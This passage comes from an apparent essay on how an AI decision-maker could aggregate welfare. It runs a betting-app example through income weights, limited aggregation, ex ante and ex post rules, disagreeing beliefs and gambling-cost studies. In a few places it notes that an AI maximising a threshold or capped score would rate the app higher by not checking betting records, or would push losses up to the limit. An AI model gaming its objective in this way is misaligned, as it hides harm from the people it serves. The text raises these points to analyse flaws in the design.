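The weights are only accurate for small changes. A heavy bettor's loss of $6,000 is 15 per cent of their income, and each dollar lost hurts a little more than the one before. Adding up the logarithms of people's equivalent incomes allows for this. The result, converted back into dollars at an income of $50,000, is about −$137,700 instead of −$122,500. The treasury's weight is also a guess, based on the assumption that the money reaches people on about $50,000. If the town spent it all on people earning $40,000, both of the totals for η = 1 would rise by $18,750.

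Economists who oppose weights often reply that taxes and benefits can help poorer people more cheaply than favouring them in every other decision. That reply holds only if somebody redistributes the money. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, criticises cost-benefit studies that rely on compensation that nobody pays. He discusses a review article on criminal justice policy by Patricio Domínguez-Rivera and Steven Raphael. Because people with more money will pay more for safety, such a calculation would support moving police officers from a poor neighbourhood to a rich one, even if nobody compensated the poorer residents for their lost protection.

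### Weights in official practice

Britain's official formula is in HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the finance ministry's guidance on judging government proposals. It sets η at 1.3, based on a review of international evidence, and uses national median income, adjusted for household size and make-up, as the reference. Analysts who use weights must also show the unweighted result. The Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* (February 2026) instead assumes an η of 1.0 when comparing people today with richer people in the future, though it lists 1.3 and 1.5 among the plausible estimates.

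The United States briefly adopted weights in 2023, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, to recommend an η of 1.4. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) report in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that agencies still had to present "traditionally weighted" estimates, which give every dollar equal weight. The office rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, which encourages agencies to study who gains and who loses but doesn't mention weights.

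Official formulas have had little effect on regulation. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu, 2026) examined 907 cost-benefit analyses from 2016 to 2020. Five of the 489 British analyses used weights, and none from the United States or the European Union did. All five came from the same department, and four were about raising the minimum wage or subsidising energy bills for poorer households. One of the energy analyses weighted a pound at 5.3 for the poorest tenth of households and 0.3 for the richest tenth. The study left out most tax and spending decisions, where British officials may use weights more often.

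The minimum-wage analyses weighted the workers' gains but not the employers' costs. In 2020 this produced a £2 billion benefit to workers against a £1.7 billion cost to businesses. Weighting only one side can greatly skew a result. If the town weighted the heavy bettors and the relatives but left the owners' profit at full value, the face-value total would be +$120,000 instead of +$52,500.

### Asking the public how much equality matters

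A designer could also ask people which rule they want. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, surveyed 300 people in the UK, with quotas for age, sex and party. Participants read about five imaginary people, ranging from someone with a job they love and a close family to someone who is too ill to work and always lonely. Before or after rating each life from 0 to 10, they chose between a certain life and a gamble on a better or worse one. Some choices involved a medical risk to themselves, and others involved a policy affecting a whole society.

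Most participants were cautious about their own lives, and they were more averse to inequality in society than to personal risk. Their political views made no difference. The stronger aversion to inequality counts against the claim that people value equality only because they dislike risk. But the survey was small and the choices were imaginary, and part of the gap may come from the switch between a medical setting and a political one. If the gap is real, averaging life-satisfaction scores gives too little weight to people's concern about inequality. The Green Book's "wellbeing year" works much like an average, since it puts the same price on a one-point rise in life satisfaction for a year whether the person starts at 2 or at 8.

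A weighted sum could still respect these answers if each person's utility included a dislike of inequality. Ann and Ben might then turn down the coin toss that gives one of them 3 and the other 1, and an AI that chose the certain 1.9 would no longer be overruling them. But a preference for equality is partly about what other people have. A designer who excludes offence at other people's gambling because it concerns how others live would need a reason to include a dislike of inequality.

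Manski thinks economists too often avoid such questions by assuming that people care only about their own circumstances. He argues that researchers often choose a welfare function because it is easy to work with, and that the result can be far from what a varied population wants. Standard climate models, for example, rank policies by total world output, regardless of who receives it. People may also have views about the aggregation rule itself, but economists rarely ask about them. Using one η for everybody is open to the same criticism, since it assumes that the value of an extra dollar falls at the same rate for everyone as they get richer.

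He also suspects that some economists pick a welfare function because it supports a policy they already favour. In the betting app example, an analyst's choices can turn a net gain into a net loss. With relatives and owners counted, a consultant for the operator could report +$135,000 by using face value and no weights, while an opponent could report −$150,400 by using informed value and the American η of 1.4.

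## Weighing many small gains against a few severe losses

Income weights make a poorer person's loss count for more, but enough small gains can still outweigh it. The betting app has 900 light bettors who each gain $50 a year and 20 heavy bettors who, at informed value, each lose $6,000 a year, which could ruin them over several years. The unweighted total, including relatives and owners, is −$5,000. Suppose 101 more light bettors joined, and the money they lost to the app just covered the cost of serving them. The total would rise to +$50, and an AI maximising it would keep the app, even though the heavy bettors would be no better off.

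### The man in the transmitter room

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known case against adding up small gains to outweigh a severe loss in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In Dougherty's retelling (*Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, 2013), a worker at a television station has fallen onto electric cables and is in agony. Turning off the power would end his pain, but billions of people would miss the climax of the World Cup final. Scanlon holds that we should turn off the power, however many people are watching.

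The argument is that nobody experiences the viewers' combined disappointment. Each viewer misses part of a match, and adding more viewers doesn't make it worse for any of them. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) describes this as respect for the separateness of persons, which requires comparing one individual's potential loss with another's. Likewise, no one person in the town enjoys all $45,000 of the light bettors' fun.

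Unlike the worker, the heavy bettors chose to bet and got some enjoyment from it. Their relatives are more like him, because other people's entertainment harms them and they get nothing in return.

### A chain from headaches to death

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends adding up harms, however small each one is. He argues in small steps that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one person's early death. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, enough broken ankles are worse than one mutilation, and enough mutilations are worse than one death. If it takes 1,000 of the lesser harm at each step, a trillion headaches are worse than a death.

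Someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step or give up transitivity. Rejecting the last step means holding that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. Giving up transitivity means that there may be no best option. Norcross imagines a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion mild headaches. If each is worse than one of the others, then whatever the driver chooses, another option would have been better.

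He also points out that we already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives each year, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. But most drivers who face the extra risk also get the shorter journeys, whereas the worker in the transmitter room gets nothing from the broadcast. So the example better supports exposing people to a small risk for their own benefit than leaving the worker in pain.

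Norcross's chain is about which outcomes are better. Scanlon can accept that we should help the worker without ranking every outcome, because his claim is about what we owe to each person. A designer who gives an AI a single score for outcomes can't avoid ranking them, and a ranking by numerical score is always transitive.

### Adding up only comparable claims

Many people want to add up harms in some cases but not in others. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, would let a large enough number of people facing paraplegia take priority over one person facing death, but no number of people with a one-day headache. His rule, Aggregate Relevant Claims, has five steps:

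1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete when we cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain, and the worse off they would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the largest total of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

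Maximin would put the one life first in both cases, while the priority view would let enough headaches outweigh that life. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64 per cent gave the same pair of answers as Voorhoeve. He warns that the sample probably doesn't represent even philosophers. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) attributes similar views to Scanlon and Frances Kamm. Kamm's Principle of Irrelevant Utilities excludes some gains and losses as too small to matter when others have much more at stake.

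Voorhoeve sets the threshold by asking when a person may put their own smaller harm ahead of a stranger's larger one. Someone may use their own resources to save themselves from paraplegia instead of saving a stranger's life, so paraplegia is relevant to death, but they may not cure their own headache instead, so headaches are irrelevant.

This test gives a clear answer for the transmitter room but not for the betting app. Giving up $50 of fun to spare a stranger a $6,000 loss would be generous, but it isn't obvious that morality requires it. If morality doesn't require it, the light bettors' claims are relevant and should go into the sum. If the stranger would lose their home, the case for excluding the light bettors' fun is much stronger.

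Brown (2022), in *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, objects that the test creates a spurious link between egoism and aggregation. The more self-interest we permit, the more minor claims become relevant, so someone who thinks people may be quite selfish also has to favour adding up small gains against large losses, even though the two opinions seem unrelated.

### When extra claims reverse the answer

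Voorhoeve's rule can also rank options in a circle. Suppose saving ten people from severe impairment outweighs saving one life, and saving 100 from mild impairment outweighs saving those ten. If mild impairment is irrelevant when weighed against death, saving the one life still takes priority over saving the 100. In *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (2017), Privitera argues that Voorhoeve does not solve the problems this causes.

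His defence, which Kamm shares, is that a new option can change what would be disrespectful. It is disrespectful to ignore a dying person to spare others mild impairments, but not to spare them severe ones. Tomlin finds this convincing when the groups are separate, but not when they are mixed.

A lifeboat crew is heading for 100 people who face mild impairment, instead of ten who face severe impairment, when it learns that a dying person is with the 100. If relevance depends on the strongest claim anywhere in the situation, the 100 claims are now too weak to count. The ten outweigh the dying person, so the crew must turn round, which means that adding someone in mortal danger has made a group less worth saving.

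Comparing each claim only with those on the other side avoids that result but causes another. Suppose ten people facing severe impairment narrowly outweigh one dying person. We then add one person facing a mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other. The billion new claims don't count because they are compared with a death, but the single one does because it is compared only with impairments. That one claim can therefore change the decision in favour of the dying person's side. Tomlin considers several other ways of setting the comparison and doubts that any would avoid both kinds of problem.

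The philosopher Joe Horton presents a related dilemma, which Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates with hospital wards:

| Ward | Patients | Threat to each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Death |
| B | 5 | Loss of a limb |
| C | 100 | Paraplegia |
| D | 1,000 | Loss of a finger |

On Hart's assumptions, ward B takes priority over ward A, and D over C. Suppose administrators merge A with C and B with D. A alone takes priority over D alone, because lost fingers are irrelevant to a death. If the merged ward B and D still takes priority, then adding C's 100 paraplegia patients to A and only B's five limb patients to D reverses the decision between A and D in D's favour, even though A gained more patients with worse conditions.

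Hart avoids this by giving priority to A and C, the two wards that lost when compared separately. He matches each claim with the competing claim closest to it in strength. The paraplegia cases cancel the lost limbs, which leaves a death to be weighed against lost fingers. He accepts the reversal because combining the wards changes which claims compete, much as a football team can win with players who are individually weaker than their opponents.

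Hart's matching rule seems a reasonable fix for a single decision, but its results can depend on what counts as one decision. A hospital AI could choose different patients to treat depending on whether its software handled two wards together or separately.

### The same rule used three times

Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* describes a rescuer who faces three choices on successive days. Suppose saving 20 arms outweighs saving one life, and saving 20 fingers outweighs saving one arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life.

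| Day | Option the rule selects | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 40 arms | 2 lives |
| Tuesday | 1,600 fingers | 80 arms |
| Wednesday | 1 life | 3,200 fingers |

The rescuer saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. The rejected options would have saved exactly twice as many of each.

Wu replies that supporters of limited aggregation must choose between judging each choice by the people it affects and judging the whole plan. Judging day by day explains the three verdicts, but it requires a series of choices whose combined result it would be wrong to choose all at once. Judging the plan saves more people, but it makes the right choice on Monday depend on whether the rescuer will still be alive on Tuesday. Wu notes that other parts of ordinary morality also conflict with these principles. For example, we may refuse to suffer decades of pain to spare strangers an hour each, even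 if each extra second would be worth accepting on its own.

For an AI that makes thousands of related decisions, judging the whole plan seems better than judging each day separately, which saves only half as many people from each kind of harm. But the designer then has to specify how far ahead the plan extends.

### When any user might be the one ruined

The comparison changes if nobody knows in advance who will become a heavy bettor. Twenty of the town's 920 bettors do, which is a 1 in 46 chance. Averaging their gains and losses gives each bettor an expected loss of about $82, so the app is a bad prospect for each of them, and nobody has to weigh one person against another. If the chance were below about 1 in 121, each bettor would have an expected gain in dollars. At 1 in 200, for example, the gain would be about $20, even though the app would still ruin some users.

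That seems to justify the app to everyone, as it might justify a higher speed limit. Dougherty shows why this is hard to reconcile with Scanlon's view. Suppose someone has swallowed poison. One antidote is certain to work but leaves a headache. Another also cures the headache but has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. Giving the riskier antidote once seems permissible, and so does giving it to the next patient. After enough patients, it is nearly certain that about one in a billion has died while the rest have avoided a headache. Dougherty doesn't say which intuition we should give up. He quotes Derek Parfit's view that we shouldn't ignore a tiny chance when we take it very many times, as an AI running an app for millions of people would.

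Small risks are also a problem for relevance thresholds. Francis imagines a choice between saving one identified Californian, Ted, and saving 800 people whom a lottery will pick from eight million New Yorkers. If we multiply each claim by its probability before applying the threshold, each New Yorker's claim is only 1/10,000 as strong as Ted's claim against certain death, and so is irrelevant to it. We would then save one person instead of 800. Francis concludes that claims against small risks of death must be relevant to a claim against certain death.

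The same mistake could affect the betting app. Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest opposing claim. While nobody knows who the heavy bettors will be, each bettor's expected loss of $82 is irrelevant next to an owner's certain gain of $7,500. The AI would count the owners' profit and ignore the bettors' expected losses, which total $75,000. If betting records later identified the heavy bettors, their $6,000 losses would become relevant. An AI maximising this score would therefore rate the app more highly if it didn't check the records.

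### Three rules for an optimiser

A designer can write each position as a rule. Let g₁ to gₙ be each person's gain from the app compared with not having it, with losses as negative numbers.

- **Plain sum:** maximise g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ.
- **Relevance threshold:** maximise the same sum, but leave out any gain or loss smaller than a fraction t of the largest one on the other side.
- **Loss cap:** maximise the plain sum, but reject any option that costs someone more than a fixed amount L.

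We assume that t is one tenth, L is $5,000 and the heavy bettors are known. We also assume that the treasury's $75,000 is worth about $80 to each of the 940 adults who are neither heavy bettors nor their relatives.

| Rule | Heavy bettors at face value | Heavy bettors at informed value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | +$135,000 | −$5,000 |
| Relevance threshold | +$15,000 | −$125,000 |
| Loss cap | +$135,000 | Forbidden |

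At informed value, the threshold excludes any gain below $600, which removes the light bettors' fun and the treasury's money but keeps the owners' profit. That is an odd result for a rule meant to protect people with the most at stake. Voorhoeve's third step helps by weakening the claims of people who are already well off. With the income weights for η = 1, an owner's gain counts as $750 and a heavy bettor's loss as $7,500, which puts the owner's gain exactly on the threshold.

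The threshold also creates a jump in the total. If each light bettor's gain, including the treasury's money, rose from $599 to $600, all 900 gains would count and the total would go from −$125,000 to +$415,000. An AI could exploit this by concentrating benefits. If the treasury gave its $75,000 to ten people instead of spreading it out, the total would rise to −$50,000 with no extra money. A designer could phase claims in around the threshold, which would remove the jump but not the circles.

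There is also no easy way to keep a single ranking while refusing to let tiny gains add up. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010) proves that maximin follows from two conditions. Copying the whole population the same number of times in every option must not change the ranking, and tiny gains to well-off people, however many, must never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. Maximin has the opposite fault of letting a tiny gain to the worst-off outweigh any loss to others.

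A loss cap is easier to build into an optimiser, and it has a rough parallel in American safety rules. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating observes that these rules commonly require more precaution against serious physical harm than efficiency would justify. He defends this priority on the grounds that serious injuries undermine autonomy by preventing people from pursuing a wide range of aims.

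The cap allows a loss of $5,000 if the sum is positive but forbids one of $5,001, so an AI has a reason to push losses right up to the limit. Replacing the ban with a penalty that grows with the loss removes this abrupt cutoff. Subtracting $10 for each dollar above the cap gives the app a total of −$205,000 at informed value. But 4,101 more light bettors at $50 each would make that total positive, so the penalty only raises the number of small gains needed to outweigh ruin.

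The effect of a cap on losses also depends on the starting point. The cap forbids licensing the app if the town doesn't have it, because each heavy bettor would lose $6,000, but also forbids closing the app if it already exists, because each owner would lose $7,500. To avoid favouring the status quo, the designer could set a minimum level of welfare instead of a maximum loss, but losses that left people just above the minimum would then be counted in the ordinary sum.

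## Judging a bet before or after its outcome

When the town licenses the betting app, nobody knows which of the 920 bettors will become heavy bettors. The town could judge the app by each bettor's prospects at that point (an ex ante evaluation) or by how well off the bettors end up (an ex post evaluation).

### Two orders of averaging

Write E for an expected value. Then

ex ante score = W(E[U₁], …, E[Uₙ])

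ex post score = E[W(U₁, …, Uₙ)].

An ex ante rule averages over the possible results for each person, then combines the people. An ex post rule combines the people within each result, then averages over the results. If W is a plain sum and the designer uses the same probabilities for everyone, the order makes no difference, because E[U₁ + U₂] = E[U₁] + E[U₂]. The order matters when W gives extra weight to the badly off.

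With the heavy bettors counted at informed value, the unweighted sum for the app is −$5,000 both ex ante and ex post. If the town gives priority to the badly off by applying the income weights for η = 1, the heavy bettors' losses get a weight of 1.25 ex post and the total is −$122,500, as before. Ex ante, each bettor has an expected loss of $82 and an expected income of about $49,800, so the loss gets a weight barely above 1 and the total is about −$92,800. The two totals differ only if the town uses the weights to give priority to the worse off. If it uses them just because a dollar does more for a poorer person, they belong inside each bettor's own utility, and the total is −$122,500 either way.

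### Tossing a coin for a prize

The classic argument for looking at prospects is an objection to Harsanyi's theorem, which requires society to rank prospects by expected value. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) compared giving a prize to one person outright with tossing a coin for it. The table adds two more options for Ann and Ben, and uses square roots for the priority view (γ = ½).

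| Option | Ann (heads, tails) | Ben (heads, tails) | Plain sum | Priority, ex ante | Priority, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Ann the prize | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Toss for the prize | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Give each a smaller prize | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Both win or both lose on a toss | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |

Diamond thought the toss was better than giving Ann the prize, because it gives Ben a fair chance. Only the ex ante rule ranks the toss higher. The plain sum and the ex post rule rank the two options equally, because one person ends up with 4 and the other with 0 either way.

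Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, replies that if a fair chance matters, then losing a fair toss is better for Ben than never having had a chance. The zeros in the table omit this benefit, and a designer who corrects them can keep judging outcomes. The ex ante rule also seems to recommend tossing for ever, because once Ann has won the toss, the choice is again between giving her the prize and tossing for it. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered that the rule can take account of the earlier toss.

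Fleurbaey objects to ex ante rules mainly because they can approve a change that is sure to turn out badly. He imagines a change in climate that will either help the high latitudes and hurt the low ones, or do the reverse. Either way, the distribution of welfare ends up much worse than before. If nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante rule counts the change as harmless, even though the same rule would rank both possible results below the present.

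The usual ex post rule has a fault too. It can overrule a preference that everyone shares, just as the product rule did when Ann and Ben preferred a toss to a certain 1.9 each. It does so even when they win or lose together and the toss can't create any inequality between them. The ex post priority rule picks a certain 1.9 each over that shared toss, by 2.76 to 2. Fleurbaey's remedy is to work out, for each result, the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it:

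e = g⁻¹((g(U₁) + … + g(Uₙ)) ÷ n).

The rule then maximises the expected value of e. For the shared toss, e is either 4 or 0, which averages 2. This is more than the 1.9 each could have for certain, so the rule prefers the toss, as Ann and Ben would want. When they toss for a single prize, e is 1 whoever wins, so the rule prefers a certain 1.9 each.

The remedy's drawback is that the ranking can now depend on people whom the decision doesn't affect. If Ben has 2 for certain and only Ann faces a toss between 4 and 0, the expected value of e is 1.71, whereas it would be 2 if Ann also had 2 for certain. The rule therefore ranks the toss below the certain 2, even though Ann is indifferent and Ben is unaffected. In practice the people who face no risk at all are the dead, and it would be odd for a town's betting policy to depend on how well its past residents lived. Fleurbaey proves that this problem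 is hard to avoid. A rule must follow a weighted sum of expected utilities if it never prefers an option whose results are all worse and also respects the wishes of any group that shares a risk while everyone else faces none.

His case for judging outcomes still seems stronger for the betting app. When Ann and Ben toss for a prize, an observer already knows that one will have 4 and the other 0, but not which. The town is in nearly the same position. It can expect about 20 heavy bettors but doesn't know who they will be, and learning their names wouldn't change how bad their losses are.

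### A bet that both sides expect to win

So far, everyone has agreed about the probabilities. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben bet $100 at even odds on a local election, and each thinks their own chance of winning is 60 per cent. Each expects to gain

0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100 = $20.

Their expected gains add up to $40, but the bet only moves $100 from one of them to the other. Even the plain sum now depends on whether we take expectations before or after adding up the gains and losses. An AI that totalled people's own expected gains would record $40 of welfare from this bet and $400 from the same bet at ten times the stake.

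If Ann and Ben agreed on the probability p that Ann wins, at least one of them would refuse the bet. Ann's expected gain is $200p − $100 and Ben's is $100 − $200p. These sum to zero, so at least one person can't expect to gain, and a risk-averse person turns down a bet with an expected gain of zero or less.

Yet if neither Ann nor Ben minds risk very much, both want the bet, and the Pareto principle then ranks betting above not betting. One response is that people are the best judges of their own affairs, including what they believe. But Ann and Ben's beliefs contradict each other, whereas differences in taste do not. If Ann likes apples and Ben likes bananas, they can swap fruit and both be right.

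### Agreement for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. His example is a poor country deciding whether to accept a free bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that a way of life it considers backward will disappear, and welcomes this. The other group treasures that way of life and expects the bridge to add only a little convenience. Both groups want the bridge, but each would oppose it if it shared the other's forecast.

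Mongin argues that a preference has no authority over a social observer apart from the reasons behind it. When people share a preference for conflicting reasons, the observer has no basis for endorsing or rejecting it. He considers a restricted principle under which unanimous preferences bind the observer if and only if people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind them. Ann and Ben disagree about who will probably win and about who should get the money, so under this principle their agreement to bet doesn't bind the observer.

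The restriction also avoids a known impossibility. Mongin and others proved that when people's beliefs and tastes differ, a society that maximises expected utility and respects every unanimous preference (the Pareto principle) must adopt one person's beliefs or utilities. According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), it remains difficult to satisfy the Pareto principle without ignoring some people, even if society can treat their beliefs flexibly.

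Mongin doesn't think the restricted principle is safe, because people can agree on a probability and all be wrong for a reason the observer can see. Suppose 10 per cent of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Ann and Ben each draw a ball in private, put it back, and say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Each has drawn a white ball and assumes the other drew black, so both answer "odd". An observer who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is even. An AI that holds many people's private data could often be in the observer's position.

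It doesn't help either if people accept only the same range of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example of two politicians who share one set of possible beliefs but still agree on a policy for conflicting reasons.

### Two tests for a bet

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, keep the Pareto principle and add a condition. A person is involved in a change if there is at least one possible state of the world in which it makes a difference to them. Option f then counts as an improvement on option g when:

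1. everyone involved prefers f to g, given their own beliefs; and
2. there is some single belief under which everyone involved would prefer f to g.

Ann and Ben's bet meets the first condition but fails the second. It would fail even if they were indifferent to risk, because neither strictly gains at 50 per cent.

A deal can be acceptable even when the parties hold different beliefs. Suppose the founder of a company gives it a 90 per cent chance of success but can't face risking her own $1 million. An investor who gives it only a 30 per cent chance puts up the money in return for half of a $10 million profit. If the investor shared the founder's optimism, both would still want the deal, so it passes. The deal's purpose is to move risk to someone who minds it less, and it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

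Nobody needs to actually hold the shared belief. A regulator or an AI can therefore apply the second condition knowing only people's utilities, which is useful when people might lie about their beliefs. But allowing beliefs that nobody holds makes the test sensitive to far-fetched possibilities. If Ann and Ben's contract also promised each of them a fortune in the event of a miracle, the bet would pass under a belief that made miracles likely enough. Gilboa and Samuelson have since suggested, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, that the test may be too narrow for people who don't assign exact probabilities.

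Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, set people's own expectations aside. Their criterion is for cases where a planner is sure that somebody's beliefs are distorted but can't tell whose. The planner treats every weighted average of people's beliefs as reasonable, which for Ann and Ben means any probability between 40 and 60 per cent that Ann wins. The criterion has two versions:

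- Given a social welfare function, x is belief-neutral superior to y if expected welfare is at least as high with x under every reasonable belief, and strictly higher under at least one.
- Without a welfare function, y is belief-neutral inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some feasible alternative makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The alternative may be different for each belief.

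Suppose Ann and Ben are equally well off and equally risk-averse, and the planner adds up their utilities. Whoever wins, the loser loses more utility than the winner gains, so not betting is belief-neutral superior. The bet is also belief-neutral inefficient, because a sure payment could give both of them the same expected money without the risk. Ben could hand Ann $20 if her chance of winning is 60 per cent, and she could hand him $20 if it is 40 per cent.

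| Principle | Verdict on the bet, if both are risk-averse |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Pareto principle | Better than not betting |
| Mongin's restricted principle | Unanimity doesn't count, so no verdict |
| No-betting condition | Not an improvement, but not ranked below not betting |
| Belief-neutral criterion | Worse than not betting |

If Ann and Ben were indifferent to risk, the belief-neutral planner would see no loss, because the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. The planner would see a loss if settling the bet cost money. Brunnermeier and his co-authors describe two economists who bet $100 on whether a pillow had a natural filling. Each was 90 per cent sure of being right. They had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to come out $35 ahead, but together they were certain to lose $50, whatever anyone believed about the filling.

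If the town's bettors cared only about winning money, the app would be like the pillow. Its $140,000 of running costs would be lost whoever won, and adding the harm to relatives would bring the total to −$220,000.

### Enjoyment and information

Most bettors care about more than winning, and betting can be fun even for someone with accurate beliefs about the odds. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that the two economists' entertainment might have been worth a pillow, and suggest that a planner could ask them. Counting fun also changes the result of the no-betting condition. If Ann and Ben both thought the odds were 50–50, each would expect to break even and enjoy election night, so the bet passes if the enjoyment outweighs their dislike of risk. Counting the bettors' enjoyment, worth $215,000 at informed value, raises the app's total from −$220,000 to −$5,000.

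This is a good defence of the light bettors. It is weaker where the fun depends on a false hope of winning.

Another reply is that betting produces information. When a trader pays for research and trades on it, others can learn part of the findings from prices for free, so if everyone started from the same beliefs, they would do too little research. Traders convinced they know better have an extra reason to investigate, and anyone who uses the resulting prices to insure against a risk can benefit.

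The belief-neutral criterion can also fail to give a ranking when a bet produces information. In another version of the pillow story, one bettor is 90 per cent sure that the pillow contains poison, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to society. Cutting it open has an expected social gain of $85 under that bettor's belief and an expected loss of $35 under the other's. The planner can't rank the options, and Brunnermeier and his co-authors recommend leaving the market alone in such cases.

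How much this helps a betting market depends on who uses its prices. Odds on an election or a harvest could inform people who have to plan for the result. A private bet between Ann and Ben produces no public prices, and the odds on a football match are of little use to people who aren't betting on it.

### An AI that settles bets between its owners

Gilboa and colleagues think the case for limiting bets is strongest when an institution manages other people's money. Someone might defend Ann's right to act on her own beliefs, but few would defend a pension fund that accepted poor returns because it had adopted an overly optimistic belief on its members' behalf. An AI that makes decisions for several people also acts on behalf of others, who may disagree about the facts.

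In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) work out what an AI serving several people must do for its policy to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one of them without being worse for another. Each person judges policies by their own beliefs. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between two people, whom we can call Ann and Ben. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Ann is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Ben is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

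Splitting the cake gives Ann and Ben a utility of 20 each. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Ann if it is red and to Ben if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, so both prefer it to splitting. No robot with fixed weights on their utilities can carry it out. With equal weights, the robot splits the cake after seeing its colour, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. If Ann's weight is more than twice Ben's, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

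Critch and Russell prove that at each step a Pareto-optimal AI chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂ × E₂[U₂].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and P₁ is the probability, under the first person's original beliefs, of everything the AI has observed so far, given its actions. E₁ is the expectation under that person's beliefs after updating on those observations. If the cake is red, P is 0.9 for Ann and 0.1 for Ben, so her weight becomes nine times his and she gets all of it. When people have the same beliefs, P is the same for everyone, the weights stay fixed, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

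The shifts accumulate, so Ann and Ben are in effect betting their influence over the AI. Suppose that on each of ten separate questions, Ann gives one answer a 60% probability and Ben gives it 40%. If Ann's favoured answer is right on seven, the AI then gives her utility about five times the weight of his. If she is right on all ten, the ratio is about 58.

The theorem assumes that Ann and Ben know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch and Russell note that such a deal depends on both sides upholding it after its implicit bets have been settled, when the loser has good reason to want new terms. They are interested in such deals because two countries that might otherwise race to build separate military AIs may find a shared one more attractive if each expects to do well out of it. They later developed the idea with Nishant Desai as "negotiable reinforcement learning", a name from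 *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017).

Economists studying conflicting beliefs have recently been warier of such agreements. *Robust Social Planning* (2025), for instance, builds on the belief-neutral criterion and studies a planner who fears that people's beliefs are distorted. By these standards the cake policy is a bet. No shared belief could make both people prefer it to an even split, because the chance of a red cake would have to be both above two thirds and below one third. Under any shared belief, their expected total is 30 from the bet and 40 from the split.

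Whether to accept the shifting weights therefore depends on what the AI is for. They are reasonable terms between parties who could each refuse the deal, because both expect to do better than under fixed weights. They are much harder to defend as a measure of society's welfare, since a mistaken forecast doesn't make a person's losses matter less. Suppose a bettor thinks she has a 1 per cent chance of losing control, and the app's operator thinks the chance is 10 per cent. If she does lose control, an AI following the formula would cut her weight relative to the operator's to a tenth of what it was, just as her losses began.

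## What studies of gambling count, and the totals they reach

The betting app example uses invented figures for how much heavy bettors lose and how many relatives they harm. Researchers who study real gambling have to estimate these figures, often by asking people who are reluctant to answer. They also face the same choices as the town about who counts, what counts as a loss and how to add losses up, and much of the gap between their totals comes from those choices. Amounts are in Australian dollars until the American studies.

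### Counting both enjoyment and harm

The Productivity Commission's 1999 inquiry put figures on both the pleasure and the damage of gambling. For its largest survey, interviewers screened more than 10,600 adults by telephone across every state and territory. They kept a random quarter of the occasional gamblers and half of the non-gamblers. The Commission then reweighted the answers to match the adult population.

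The Commission identified problem gamblers with the South Oaks Gambling Screen, a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether people chase their losses or feel guilty about gambling. It counted anyone who scored 5 or more as a problem gambler, which came to 2.1 per cent of adults, or about 290,000 people. Roughly 130,000 of them had severe problems. Problem gamblers lost $12,200 a year on average, against just under $650 for other gamblers, and accounted for about a third of all the money lost. The Commission also estimated that each problem gambler affects between 5 and 10 other people, compared with only two in the betting-app example.

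These numbers are probably too low. The Commission asked 401 problem gamblers in counselling how they would have responded to such a survey before they sought help. Only 29 per cent said they would have answered honestly, and 24 per cent would have refused to take part.

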